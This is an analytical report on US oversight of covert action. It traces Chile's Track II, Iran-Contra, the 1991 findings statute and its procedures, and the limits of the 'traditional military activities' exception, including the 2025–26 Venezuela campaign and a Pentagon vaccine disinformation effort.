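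A Chilean military court found that Viaux's followers had killed Schneider with handguns. The U.S. Senate report concluded that the CIA's weapons were probably not involved, and that American officials had not wanted Schneider to die, though they should have foreseen the risk. But the group the CIA had warned off and the group it had armed were not clearly separate. The court found that the killers had also taken part in the attempts of 19 and 20 October, and that Viaux and Valenzuela had been in touch throughout. The shooting helped Allende because the army rallied behind the constitution, as the CIA station had predicted on 9 October.

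### Did the White House call it off?

Kissinger testified that the White House ended Track II at the meeting on 15 October and heard nothing more about it, and Haig supported him. If that is true, the CIA armed kidnappers without authority. CIA officials testified that the White House knew they were continuing, in which case it probably also knew of the abduction plan in advance.

The CIA's memorandum of the meeting, which Kissinger accepted as substantially correct, partly supports each side. It records a decision to "de-fuse the Viaux coup plot, at least temporarily" and an instruction to preserve the agency's capability for later operations, which fits Kissinger's memory of a stand-down. But it also records Kissinger telling the agency to keep pressing on "every Allende weak spot in sight". The next day, headquarters cabled Santiago that it was "firm and continuing policy that Allende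 be overthrown by a coup". Kissinger argued that this cable contradicted the meeting, and that the CIA had good reason to write a memorandum that preserved as much of its authority as possible.

The evidence for the following week is weaker. Valenzuela's plan reached headquarters on the morning of 19 October, and Karamessines's calendar shows a meeting with Haig that afternoon. Karamessines said he would certainly have reported the plan to Kissinger promptly. Haig did not remember the meeting, and no note of it has been found. On 20 October headquarters pressed the station for news because it had to answer "queries from high levels". Karamessines took this to mean that the White House knew of the plan and wanted to know the result. Kissinger thought the cable suggested he had not been told beforehand.

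The senators could not question Nixon or see his calendar or Kissinger's. They also could not establish who had directed the attaché. He had received orders in the names of two generals at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. One general denied authorising the messages, and the other recalled only an early request for help. The Department of Defense could not produce any relevant documents, and a colonel testified that his own memoranda were missing from the files.

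The committee's evidence establishes that Nixon ordered the CIA to promote a coup, and that the agency knew of the kidnapping plans when it supplied the guns. It also makes Kissinger's claim of a complete halt on 15 October hard to accept, since the memorandum he endorsed postponed one man's plot and called for continued pressure. It does not show that anyone told Kissinger about Valenzuela's plan or the weapons. CIA officials did not think they needed permission for each step. They expected the White House to object if it disliked what they reported, so even by the agency's account there would be no signed approval.

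### What the other members could have found out

The 40 Committee kept meeting about Chile throughout Track II. After a meeting on 22 September, Kissinger kept Karamessines behind and, according to the CIA's record, told him that their handling of the problem in front of the others "had been perfect". On 14 October Karamessines told the committee, with Korry present, that "a coup climate does not presently exist". Kissinger remarked that there seemed little the United States could do, and the others agreed. The same day, a cable authorised the attaché to offer two Chilean generals material support for a coup, short of armed intervention.

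Johnson, Packard and Moorer had no way to discover this. The president had ordered the CIA, on which they relied for their facts, to deceive them by omission. Their chairman was the official to whom the agency reported on Track II. They could not read the special cable channel, and the ambassador, who might have warned them, knew no more than they did. Ray Cline, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, heard about the operation in general terms from a subordinate and from former colleagues at the CIA, but this gave him no formal way to challenge a presidential order.

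The 40 Committee's authority could still restrain the CIA when the president had not overridden it. In November 1971, the Santiago station suggested that its contacts in the Chilean military should aim at a coup. Headquarters refused and cautioned that the agency did not have the committee's approval to become involved in one.

The full committee also might not have rejected Track II. On 7 October, apparently with the committee's authority, Washington allowed Korry to tell Chilean officers that it would reconsider cuts in military aid if they blocked Allende. Kissinger testified that the two tracks were merging. But Track I depended on at least Frei's acquiescence, which he never gave. At a meeting on Track II, its supporters would have had to explain why they were proceeding without him, a few days after both the embassy and the CIA had advised that a coup was not feasible.

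### Would a duty to report outside the executive have helped?

Congress had little chance to intervene in 1970. Of the 33 covert projects in Chile that the 40 Committee approved between 1963 and 1974, the CIA briefed legislators in some fashion on eight, and it left Track II out of its briefings. The Church Committee blamed the agency for not volunteering details and Congress for mostly not asking for them. A duty to report the 40 Committee's approvals would not have covered Track II, which that committee never approved, so the duty would have had to apply to the operation itself.

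A written order would have made the later dispute much easier to resolve. It could have specified whether the CIA was allowed to help with a kidnapping, and any change on 15 October would have needed a second document. Someone at the White House would have had to approve or forbid the abduction in writing. That might not have saved Schneider, since Kissinger and Haig agreed that the White House would almost certainly have approved a persuasive plan.

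Telling legislators might have had more effect. If Karamessines was right that the planners feared the State Department's objections, they had more reason to fear objections from legislators, whom the president could not dismiss. But only 37 days passed between Nixon's order and the shooting, so under a rule that allowed notice after the fact, legislators could easily have learned of the operation only after the general was dead. Those who shared Nixon's fear of Allende might not have objected even if told in time.

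Nixon hid the operation from his own secretary of state and might have hidden it from Congress as well, whatever the law required. Compliance would then have depended on Helms and his officers, who believed the plan was close to hopeless but carried it out because the president had ordered it. A statute would have given them a legal ground for refusing and a personal risk if they went along, neither of which they had in 1970.

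Without such a duty, the public waited five years for a full account. Even then, the National Security Archive notes, President Ford's White House pressed the senators hard to withhold the assassination report. The senators held only one public hearing on covert action, and it was about Chile, according to the opening statement in the Church Committee's *Hearing Held Before Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations*. By then the law required a presidential finding, but it still depended on CIA officers to refuse an order that came without one.

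## Iran-Contra and the law on presidential findings

The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 required the American president to approve each covert operation himself and required that Congress be told about it. In 1985 and 1986, White House officials evaded both requirements when they sold missiles to Iran and armed rebels in Nicaragua. The current law on covert action dates from 1991, and Congress wrote much of it in response to these operations.

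### The rules from 1974 to 1980

Under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, the CIA could not spend appropriated funds on a covert action without a presidential finding and notice to Congress. A president could no longer leave the decision to a body such as the 40 Committee and claim not to have known. But the amendment required notice only "in a timely fashion", without setting a number of days.

Ford's Operations Advisory Group lasted little more than a year. In 1977 Carter gave its work to the Special Coordination Committee, part of the National Security Council (NSC). The national security adviser chaired the committee, and its members were much the same as the earlier group's. The attorney general and the budget director attended as observers until January 1978, when they became full members. A working group, usually led by Carter's deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, studied proposals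 before the committee did. The working group gradually fell out of use, and by late 1979 Aaron was running a less formal group that officials called, among other things, the Black Chamber.

Because Hughes-Ryan required a finding even for small projects, officials late in the Ford administration began to use "worldwide" findings, which covered low-risk work towards a broad goal in any country where the CIA had the means. According to the State Department, the CIA then wrote papers called Perspectives, which set out the themes to stress, and the department cleared them. At first neither the president nor the Special Coordination Committee had to see these papers. Riskier work needed either its own finding or a memorandum of notification, which adds to or changes an existing finding. Until 1978, when the president began to authorise worldwide actions as separate items, his signature could cover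 operations he had never considered individually.

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number of committees the president had to inform to two, the House and Senate intelligence committees. It also let him tell only the Gang of Eight in advance. If he gave no prior notice, he had to inform the two committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he had not told them earlier. Under Carter, the CIA typically told Congress about new operations within 48 hours, but no law required this.

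### Reagan's procedure on paper

On 18 January 1985 the Reagan administration adopted directive NSDD 159, *Covert Action Policy Approval and Coordination Procedures*, which required the president to approve every finding in writing, whichever agency was to carry out the operation. A draft went first to a Planning and Coordination Group of senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the vice president's office. It then went to the National Security Planning Group, made up of the president, the vice president, the secretaries of State and Defense, the CIA's director and a few close aides.

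Members normally had at least four working days to study the papers at each stage, and the attorney general had three full days for legal review. Any dissents went to the president with the group's recommendation. Each year the National Security Planning Group had to review every operation and ask the president whether to continue it.

The directive also required officials to create as few documents as possible. It allowed two record copies of an approved finding, one for the NSC staff and one for the agency carrying out the operation. A new compartment called VEIL restricted who could read the documents. Congress would receive a briefing and an undated, unsigned summary, but not the finding itself.

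Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, signed the memorandum that sent NSDD 159 to the cabinet. Seven months later, he was handling missile sales to Iran outside the directive's procedures.

### Missiles for hostages

In the summer of 1985 militants in Lebanon, most of them probably linked to Iran, were holding seven Americans hostage. Iran wanted weapons for its war with Iraq, but the United States had embargoed arms sales to Iran. Israel had American-made missiles and was willing to sell them to Iran if Washington approved and replaced them. McFarlane took the idea to Reagan. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, and Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, opposed it. According to McFarlane, Reagan telephoned him within days to say Israel could go ahead.

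Reagan gave three accounts of this decision to the Tower Commission (1987), the three-member board he had appointed to investigate. He first said he had approved the sale in August. About two weeks later he said he had not approved it in advance, and then he wrote that he could not remember. The board thought it plausible that he had approved it in advance.

Israel delivered its first TOW anti-tank missiles to Iran on 30 August 1985 and more in September, and the kidnappers released one hostage. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) counted 504 missiles, while the Tower Commission's figures add up to 508. Reagan had not signed a finding or told Congress.

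The United States became directly involved in November, when Israel planned to send 80 Hawk anti-aircraft missiles through a third country. That country refused to let the aircraft land. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, an officer on the NSC staff, turned to the CIA, which provided an airline it secretly owned to carry the missiles. Eighteen reached Iran, and no hostages were released. The CIA had taken part in a covert action without a finding. A Senate committee's staff concluded that this broke the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*.

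On 5 December Reagan signed a finding meant to authorise the Hawk shipment retroactively. It described a plain exchange of arms for hostages. John Poindexter, who had just succeeded McFarlane, destroyed the finding a year later because, he testified, it would have embarrassed the president.

Shultz and Weinberger objected again at a meeting with Reagan on 7 December, and Weinberger argued that the sales would be illegal. McFarlane flew to London to offer the Iranians better relations without arms, and afterwards recommended stopping the sales. Reagan decided to continue them. On 6 January 1986 he signed a draft finding, possibly in error. The CIA's general counsel then warned that letting Israel sell its American weapons might violate the Arms Export Control Act. On the attorney general's advice, Reagan chose to sell the missiles directly. He signed a new finding on 17 January. The CIA was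 to buy the missiles from the Pentagon and transfer them to Iran.

In this finding, Reagan directed the CIA's director to "refrain from reporting" it to Congress (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Poindexter noted by hand that he had briefed the president orally from the covering memorandum (Los Angeles Times, *Text of North Memo on Iran Arms Sales*, 1987). Reagan told the Tower Commission that he had not read the memorandum.

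Unlike the December document, the January finding came before the shipments it authorised. The 1980 law allowed a president to delay notice to Congress, but Reagan set no date for giving it. Several months later William Casey, the CIA's director, signed an addendum to his informal agreement with the Senate intelligence committee on reporting covert action. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), he agreed to give prior notice when an ongoing operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time. When he signed, missiles were already going to Iran under a finding that the committee had not seen.

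North had written in his memorandum that sales would stop if the first 1,000 missiles did not free all the hostages. Iran received the missiles in February, no hostages were freed, and the sales continued. In May McFarlane, by then a private citizen, led a secret mission to Tehran. North urged Poindexter to bring Shultz and Weinberger to a meeting with the president about the trip, but Poindexter refused. That month Poindexter told Shultz that the initiative was over. By the time a Beirut magazine exposed the mission on 3 November 1986, three hostages had been freed.

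### Money for the Contras

North was also running a secret operation in Central America to supply the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. The CIA had armed them under presidential findings, with money from Congress. In October 1984, after learning that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours without giving lawmakers adequate notice, Congress cut off all funds for the Contras' military operations. This became known as the Boland Amendment.

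Reagan told his staff to find a way to keep the Contras together "body and soul". The NSC staff, whose normal job was to advise and coordinate, took over support for the Contras from the CIA. With the president and his national security advisers, they raised $34 million from other countries, and private donors gave another $2.7 million. Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his business partner Albert Hakim set up a private organisation they called the Enterprise, which had its own aircraft, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts. It supplied the Contras for 16 months, largely at North's direction. No finding authorised this work, and McFarlane, Poindexter and North all assured Congress that the NSC staff was not doing it.

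Israel had advanced the Enterprise $1 million to transport 120 Hawk missiles, but only 18 went, leaving more than $800,000. The diversion of money from the Iran arms sales began when North told the Enterprise to spend that remainder on the Contras. After that, the Enterprise charged Iran far more than it paid the US government. It made over $6 million on the February missiles and over $8 million on Hawk parts in May, and North sent part of each profit to the Contras. Poindexter testified that he had authorised the diversion and kept it from the president.

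North also testified that Casey saw the diversion as part of a bigger plan for an "off-the-shelf" organisation that could run covert operations anywhere without Congress reviewing them. Casey died in May 1987 without testifying, and two senior CIA colleagues denied that he would have supported such a plan. The congressional committees acknowledged that the evidence about him came almost entirely from North, who had an interest in spreading the blame.

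### Why nobody stopped it

The Tower Commission concluded that the NSC process "did not fail, it simply was largely ignored". Officials kept no formal minutes, gave little notice of what meetings would cover, and never evaluated the operation's progress. The January finding did not reach some key officials. Commission member Brent Scowcroft told reporters that the problem was "one of people, not of process", according to a White House news summary held by the Reagan Library (2025).

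The board also blamed the cabinet. Shultz had asked to be told only what he needed to know for his job, and Weinberger could follow the operation through intelligence reports. Both put their opposition on record and then kept their distance from the operation. Neither insisted on a proper review when the plan changed or when the hostages were not released.

Scowcroft's explanation is fair, but the design of the procedure also made it easy to ignore. NSDD 159 had made the national security adviser and his staff responsible for circulating drafts, recording meetings and storing findings. Once they were also running the operations, nobody outside their office could easily tell when a step had been skipped. The board nevertheless advised against restructuring the system, reasoning that it belonged to the president and that he would work around any version he disliked. The 1970 Chile case supports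 that worry, but it also suggests that a committee inside the White House cannot be the only check on a president.

The congressional committees were much harsher. They found "pervasive dishonesty and inordinate secrecy" and rejected the argument that fear of leaks had made the secrecy necessary, since Iran, Israel and several arms dealers knew about the missile sales when Congress did not. They thought the NSC staff feared the outrage that disclosure in Washington would cause, and that the intelligence committees would probably have joined Shultz and Weinberger in objecting. The investigating committees could not show that Reagan knew of the diversion, but held him responsible for letting his staff believe they were carrying out his policy.

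Eight Republican members, including Cheney and Broomfield, refused to sign the majority's report. Their *Minority Report* called the affair a set of "mistakes in judgment, and nothing more". They accused the majority of an "aggrandizing theory" of Congress's powers in foreign policy, and argued that the Constitution gives foreign policy mainly to the president. They said Congress had also contributed to the trouble by leaking secrets and by trying to control policy in Central America through vague laws that it kept changing. But they thought the administration should have fought Congress openly over the Boland Amendment instead of working around it in secret, and they called Poindexter and North's falsification of records "deplorable".

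Cheney and colleagues reasonably complained that the majority treated evidence inconsistently. It relied on North's uncorroborated word about Casey's plans, but preferred an unsworn Israeli chronology to North's sworn testimony about when the diversion began. They also thought the law on covert action clearly favoured the administration. That view is somewhat defensible on notice to Congress, because the law required "timely" notice without defining the word. It is much harder to defend for the Contra operation, which had no finding.

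Before Congress changed the rules, Reagan issued NSDD 286, a directive that prohibited retroactive findings and barred the NSC staff from conducting covert action. If the president delayed notice to Congress, officials had to give it within two working days of his signing a finding, unless he ordered otherwise. Any longer delay required written reasons, which the National Security Planning Group had to reconsider at least every ten days.

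### The 1991 law, clause by clause

A directive lasts only as long as a president wants it to, so in 1991 Congress put many of these rules into a statute. That law appears, with later amendments, in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

Under subsection (a), the president must find in writing that a covert action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide orally, but someone must make a written record at the time and turn it into a finding within 48 hours. Apart from this emergency exception, a finding cannot authorise anything that has already happened, which rules out a document like the one Reagan signed in December 1985.

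Each finding must name every government agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also specify whether the president expects a third party outside the government's control, such as a foreign state or a private network, to do so. The text does not require the finding to name that third party, although the committees had recommended telling Congress who it was. A finding may not authorise a violation of the Constitution or any American statute, but the clause does not mention international law.

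Subsection (b) keeps the 1980 duty to inform the two committees, specifies that this includes reporting significant failures, and requires officials to hand over material the committees request. Since 2010, that material has explicitly included the legal basis for an action. Officials must do all this with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives them some grounds for withholding details.

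Subsection (c) requires the president to report a finding in writing as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he may still limit the report to the Gang of Eight and any other congressional leaders he chooses to include. The law also keeps the phrase "in a timely fashion" for cases where he gives no prior notice, although the investigating committees had wanted a 48-hour limit. Under a 2010 amendment, once a finding has been restricted to the Gang of Eight for 180 days, the president must either give all members of the committees access to it or explain in writing why not. Subsection (g), also added in 2010, requires him in the meantime to tell the other members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms.

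Operations change after approval, as the Bay of Pigs had shown. Subsection (d) therefore requires written notice of any significant change, and of any significant new undertaking under an old finding. The president must consider six things in deciding whether an undertaking is significant:

- a significant risk of loss of life
- an expansion of existing authorities
- significant spending
- a need to notify Congress under the funding rules
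- a significant risk to intelligence sources or methods
- a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if the activity leaks

Subsection (e) defines covert action and lists its exceptions. It excludes intelligence gathering, administrative activities, traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities, and traditional work to protect the security of government programmes. It also excludes routine support for diplomatic, military or law enforcement work, or for other overt activities of American agencies abroad. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that the reporting rules also apply to cyber capabilities when an agency uses them in a covert action.

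The section does not define "traditional" or "routine", so much depends on how the government's own lawyers interpret those words, especially for military operations.

Subsection (f) bans covert action intended to influence American politics and opinion. A false story planted abroad does not break the rule merely because it reaches American readers. Subsection (h), which Congress added in 2014, requires a written plan for responding if a type of covert activity becomes public.

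Section 3094 of the code prohibits any agency from spending money on a covert action before there is a finding, whether or not the money came from Congress. This closes much of the gap that North used. The committees had also wanted every finding to expire after a year unless the president renewed it, but section 3093 has no such rule.

### What Congress can do with the information

Like the 1980 act, the current U.S. Code gives Congress no veto over covert action. The president may go ahead even if every member of both intelligence committees objects.

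Legislators' strongest means of control is money. They can refuse to fund an operation, and section 3094 then bars intelligence agencies from using their other funds for it. The CIA also has a contingency reserve, but its director must notify Congress before drawing on it for an operation. Cutting off funds is slow, and an operation that takes a few weeks could be over before any vote. Congress passed the Boland Amendment months after it learned about the mining of the harbours. It is also hard to cut off funds when only eight members know about the operation, because they would need to win a majority among colleagues who do not know about it.

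The committees can also demand documents, question officials in closed hearings and write new restrictions into law. A private objection may be enough if the president fears a fight over next year's budget. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activities and any corrective action. All of this depends on officials being honest with the committees. In 1985 the House and Senate asked McFarlane directly about the Contras, and he denied what his staff was doing.

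### How a proposal reaches the president today

The best public description of the approval route is the White House's *Approval and Review of Covert Action* (1993), a directive also called NSD 79. President George H. W. Bush's staff sent it out on 19 January 1993, the day before he left office, to bring NSDD 286 into line with the new law. A CIA proposal moves through it as follows:

1. The CIA drafts the finding and a statement of the goals, resources, participants and risks.
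2. The Deputies Committee, a group of officials just below cabinet rank, examines the plan. The deputy national security adviser chairs it, and its members come from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs, the Justice Department, the budget office and the vice president's office.
3. If the plan raises legal questions, a working group of lawyers from the White House, the CIA and the departments considers them.
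4. The National Security Council reviews the draft, normally at a meeting. The attorney general and the budget director receive invitations, and members can send dissents to the president.
5. The NSC's legal adviser clears the draft with the president's own counsel, and the president decides whether to sign.
6. The CIA's director, or the head of another agency if the president has chosen one, notifies Congress and supplies a copy of the signed finding.

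In this process, the statute governs only the finding, its contents and the notice to Congress. The directive set up the committees and the lawyers' group, and later presidents have probably changed at least their names and membership. The CIA's internal steps are known mainly from former officers. They say a proposal starts in the division responsible for the region or subject, then goes through the agency's lawyers and a panel of senior managers before the director agrees to send it on. Outsiders cannot check how closely current officials follow these steps.

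NSD 79 itself allows the president to approve a finding on the basis of members' comments, without a meeting, and allows an urgent or unusually secret proposal to skip the Deputies Committee. Its follow-up rules, though, are stricter than the statute's. The Deputies Committee and the National Security Council must each review every covert action at least once a year. The finding lapses, and the agency loses its authority to continue, unless the president approves continuation in writing within 30 days of the council's review or directs otherwise.

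## Limits of the US law: Venezuela and the Pentagon's secret influence campaign

The law on findings applies only to covert action. Its most important exception is for "traditional military activities", a phrase the 1991 statute does not define. If a secret operation falls under that exception, the president does not have to sign a finding and nobody has to tell the intelligence committees. The American campaign against Venezuela in 2025 and 2026 and the Pentagon's earlier use of fake social media accounts to discredit a Chinese vaccine both show how important the exception is.

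### What counts as a traditional military activity

DeVine quotes the best guide to the phrase, the explanation that House and Senate negotiators attached to the 1991 law. Military personnel must carry out the activity under the control of an American military commander. The activity must relate to current or anticipated hostilities, and the United States must intend to acknowledge its role in the overall operation. Hostilities count as anticipated once the president or the secretary of defense has approved planning for them.

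Because the last condition applies to the whole operation, soldiers would not need a finding to secretly cut a city's power just before an announced invasion, even if nobody ever admitted doing it.

The law also exempts "routine support" to military activities. In 1990 the Senate intelligence committee said this meant things like false documents, foreign currency, or a house bought from a seller who does not know the buyer's purpose. It did not consider it routine to secretly recruit foreigners to help, or to try to sway a country's public opinion while hiding American sponsorship. The committee thought such work needed a finding because it was already an attempt to influence events abroad. But Congress never put that view into the statute, and the Pentagon classes the same work as "operational preparation of the environment", which it treats as a traditional military activity.

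The executive branch therefore makes the first decision about which rules apply. Seven years after its 2009 complaint, the House intelligence committee was still asking the Pentagon not to withhold information because of "arbitrary or overly technical distinctions".

Military operations do have reporting rules of their own. They mostly send the information to the four defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. DeVine sets out the main ones:

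| Type of operation | What Congress receives | Which committees |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | A finding, normally before the action starts | Intelligence |
| Secret preparation for possible military operations, from a fund of up to $15 million | A briefing every quarter | Defence |
| Killing or capturing a named person outside a declared war zone | Written notice within 48 hours | Defence |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Written notice within 48 hours | Defence |
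| Counterterrorism operations other than covert action | A briefing every month | Defence |
| Spying by the Defense Clandestine Service | A briefing every quarter | Defence and intelligence |

A few legislators sit on both kinds of committee, so some knowledge can pass between them. There are also narrower authorities that few people outside the committees follow. Turse (2026), in *Trump's Secret Wars on the World Keep Expanding*, points to one called 127e, which special operations forces use to work through foreign troops. He argues that such provisions, together with the covert action law, make it impossible for the public to count the places where the United States is fighting.

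### Who approves military cyber operations

It used to be unclear whether military cyber operations counted as covert action, because an attack on a foreign network usually works only if the target cannot trace it. According to the negotiators of the 2018 defence bill, this ambiguity had limited the Pentagon to proposing operations it could conduct openly, from computers that others could trace to the United States. They complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating the question, and the bill settled it by putting secret military cyber operations under the military exception.

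Under *10 U.S.C. § 394*, the secretary of defense must now prepare such operations and conduct them "when appropriately authorized". Either the president or the secretary can authorise them. The operation must be part of an approved military plan, deter or respond to attacks, or support "information related capabilities", a military term that includes influence work. In 2018 Trump also signed a classified directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, that let the secretary approve many operations without going through the White House each time. Members of the armed services committees had to press for access to the directive and could not read it until 2020.

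The 48-hour notice covers operations meant to have a medium or high impact on a country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting. Congress also gets a quarterly briefing on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the notice rule would not change oversight of preparatory operations, such as breaking into a network in peacetime so that the military can disable it later. Such preparation may be the most dangerous part of an operation, because a government that finds the intruder cannot know whether an attack is coming.

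If the president signs a finding for the same intrusion, the 48-hour rule no longer applies and the intelligence committees are told instead, normally in advance. They would also be told if the intrusion were called espionage, because agencies must report significant intelligence activities to them. It is reported to other committees only if it is labeled a military operation.

### Venezuela: one campaign under several laws

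The military began destroying boats in the Caribbean in early September 2025. The administration publicly announced the strikes and said the boats were carrying drugs. Two days after the first strike, Trump sent Congress a report under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending American forces into hostilities. By 15 October the strikes had destroyed at least five boats and killed 27 people, according to Castanet's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*. The strikes were open military operations, so they needed no finding.

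On 15 October The New York Times reported that Trump had secretly authorised the CIA to act in Venezuela, and he confirmed it to reporters the same day. The finding reportedly allowed the agency to carry out lethal operations, alone or alongside a larger military operation (TRT World's *Trump authorises CIA covert action in Venezuela* relays the newspaper's account). Asked whether the CIA had authority to kill Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, Trump called the question "ridiculous" and did not answer.

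Presidents very rarely acknowledge a covert action that has barely begun. But Trump acknowledged only the CIA's authority to act, not any particular operation, so its officers could still hide their part in whatever followed. Members of Congress who receive a finding may not discuss it, so outsiders cannot check when they received this one.

The first known attack on Venezuelan soil came in December. Trump told a radio interviewer that the United States had knocked out a "big facility", and CNN then reported that the CIA had hit a dock on the coast with a drone. Trump would not say who had carried it out. If CNN was right, this was the only publicly known attack in the campaign that required a finding.

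On 3 January 2026 American forces struck targets around Caracas, seized Maduro and flew him to New York to stand trial. The military reportedly also used a commercial AI model in the operation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials called members of Congress immediately afterwards, and that the mission did not allow advance notice. Trump said that Congress leaks. Under the rule on capture operations, notice to the defence committees within 48 hours may well have been enough. The CIA's preparations are harder to classify. Reuters reported that a small CIA team had been in the country since August, tracking Maduro's habits. That work probably falls under the exception for gathering intelligence, but bribing his guards would have required a finding.

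### The legal arguments over Venezuela

The administration declared that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, whose members it called unlawful combatants. It also reportedly told Congress that the boat strikes were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, because the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. These claims are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the strikes as part of a war and the second denies that they are the kind of fighting the Resolution covers.

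The administration relied on a 2020 US criminal indictment to capture Maduro and described the raid as law enforcement with military support. A Justice Department opinion written in December had concluded that the president could order the raid without congressional approval because the expected fighting would not amount to a war in the constitutional sense.

Critics in both parties objected that the boat strikes were acts of war that Congress had not authorised. Republican senators mostly preferred to describe the raid as law enforcement, though some also called it a military operation. The Bulwark's *The Rorschach Regime Change Test* argues that American police have no jurisdiction in Caracas, and that Trump weakened the law enforcement claim by threatening "a second and much larger attack". If it was a war, he needed authorisation from Congress, as his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had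 said in December.

The covert action statute also makes an exception for law enforcement, so this choice of words matters for review too. The raid was public within hours and would not have needed a finding under either description. For a quieter abduction, the description might determine whether a finding was needed.

*The Third Door*, a Common Dreams opinion article about later CIA work against Cuba, complains more broadly that a covert action can continue for as long as Congress does nothing. Under the War Powers Resolution, by contrast, a president must end the use of force within 60 days unless Congress approves it. The resolution covers only "United States Armed Forces", so an identical attack by CIA officers escapes its time limit. This comparison of the two laws is correct, but it makes the War Powers Resolution look stronger than it has been. The administration used its argument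 about "hostilities" to avoid the 60-day limit for the boat strikes without needing to involve the CIA.

### When the reports to Congress stopped

Legislators need intelligence to judge whether an operation worked. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that members of Congress and their staff had twice briefly stopped getting intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, first in the days after American forces attacked Iran in June 2025 and again after Maduro's capture. They said Gabbard's team had accused legislators of leaking to the press. Reuters reported this on 3 November 2026, in an article that The Straits Times republished as *'Little lily pads'*.

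A preliminary military intelligence assessment of the Iran strikes leaked in June, although nobody has shown publicly who was responsible. *ЗМІ* (2025), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relays from Axios that military intelligence had posted the assessment on a network it shares with Congress, and journalists had it within a day. The assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, contradicting Trump's claim to have destroyed the programme. Just afterwards, the administration restricted reports to Congress.

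In 2025, Gabbard's office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats. She resigned in June 2026, and Jay Clayton, who took over in August, has resumed those briefings. His office told Reuters that he was committed to keeping "key US government decision-makers" informed. The CIA said that it "participates fully" in producing shared assessments, which answered a different complaint in the article. The White House did not comment. No one denied the two interruptions in the replies that Reuters quoted.

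The account relies on two unnamed people. It concerns intelligence reports in general and does not show that anyone withheld a finding. But it suggests that an agency can easily weaken a committee, because legislators do not collect intelligence themselves and may not notice at once that something is missing.

### Watchdogs inside the executive

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate departments from within, can read files that legislators never see. In one night in January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Pentagon and the State Department. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general. Their offices continued under acting heads and new appointees. Inspectors general can still investigate secret programmes, but the dismissals give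 them good reason to be careful. *Our Military Needs Congress to Do Its Job*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, mentions the dismissals alongside the administration's refusal to answer congressional questions about a second strike on survivors of a boat attack.

The President's Intelligence Oversight Board is supposed to tell the president about intelligence activities that may be illegal. Its members come from a larger advisory board, and Trump chose Devin Nunes, a former congressman and close ally, to chair that larger board. Even with energetic members, the Oversight Board would be of little use against an operation the president had ordered himself, since he appoints them and receives their reports.

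The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is formally more independent, and reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member when it needs a quorum of three to act as a board. It has no general authority over covert action abroad, but it is one of the few bodies outside the agencies with the clearances to examine how those agencies might use AI on records about Americans.

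### What the new Congress plans to examine

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 250 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. House committees submit formal oversight plans only after the new Congress meets in January, so for now there are mainly statements of intent.

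Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee, told Reuters that the committee would investigate the firing of intelligence officers, the breakdown in sharing with Congress, relations with contractors and covert efforts overseas (The Straits Times, *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies*). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, has promised "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon, including its operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Pentagon's spokesman dismissed the prospect of "phony investigations" and said that the department had followed the law (Morgan, 2026, *'Vigorous Oversight' Coming To Pentagon, Top House Armed Services Democrat Says*). *California Democrats plan to investigate Trump but leave a third impeachment off* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists the Venezuela operation among the likely subjects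 of investigation.

Some members want to go further with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, has drafted articles of impeachment that accuse Hegseth of directing military operations without sufficient approval from Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who will become speaker, said he would support the articles (Reid, 2026, *Democrats plan probes of Musk, Miller, corporate America after midterm rout*).

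Subpoenas will give the new chairmen much more power than they had in the minority, but the administration may still refuse to hand over secret material. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who lost her post on Trump's National Security Council staff, argues that the administration already claims sweeping authority to withhold what overseers need (*After Good Faith*, republished by Homeland Security News Wire). The division between committees will also complicate any inquiry into Venezuela. Himes's committee can claim jurisdiction over the finding and the reported dock strike, and Smith's over the boat strikes and the raid. Neither can judge the whole campaign unless they share what they learn.

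### The campaign against China's vaccine

In June 2024 Chris Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters revealed that the American military had run a secret campaign to discredit China's Covid vaccine. The campaign began in the Philippines in the spring of 2020. Beijing had been suggesting that an American soldier brought the virus to China, and it was offering poorer countries masks and, later, vaccines. Military commanders feared that this would increase China's influence. Soldiers and contractors at a psychological operations centre in Florida used fake accounts to pose as Filipinos and cast doubt on Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which became the first Covid vaccine available in the Philippines.

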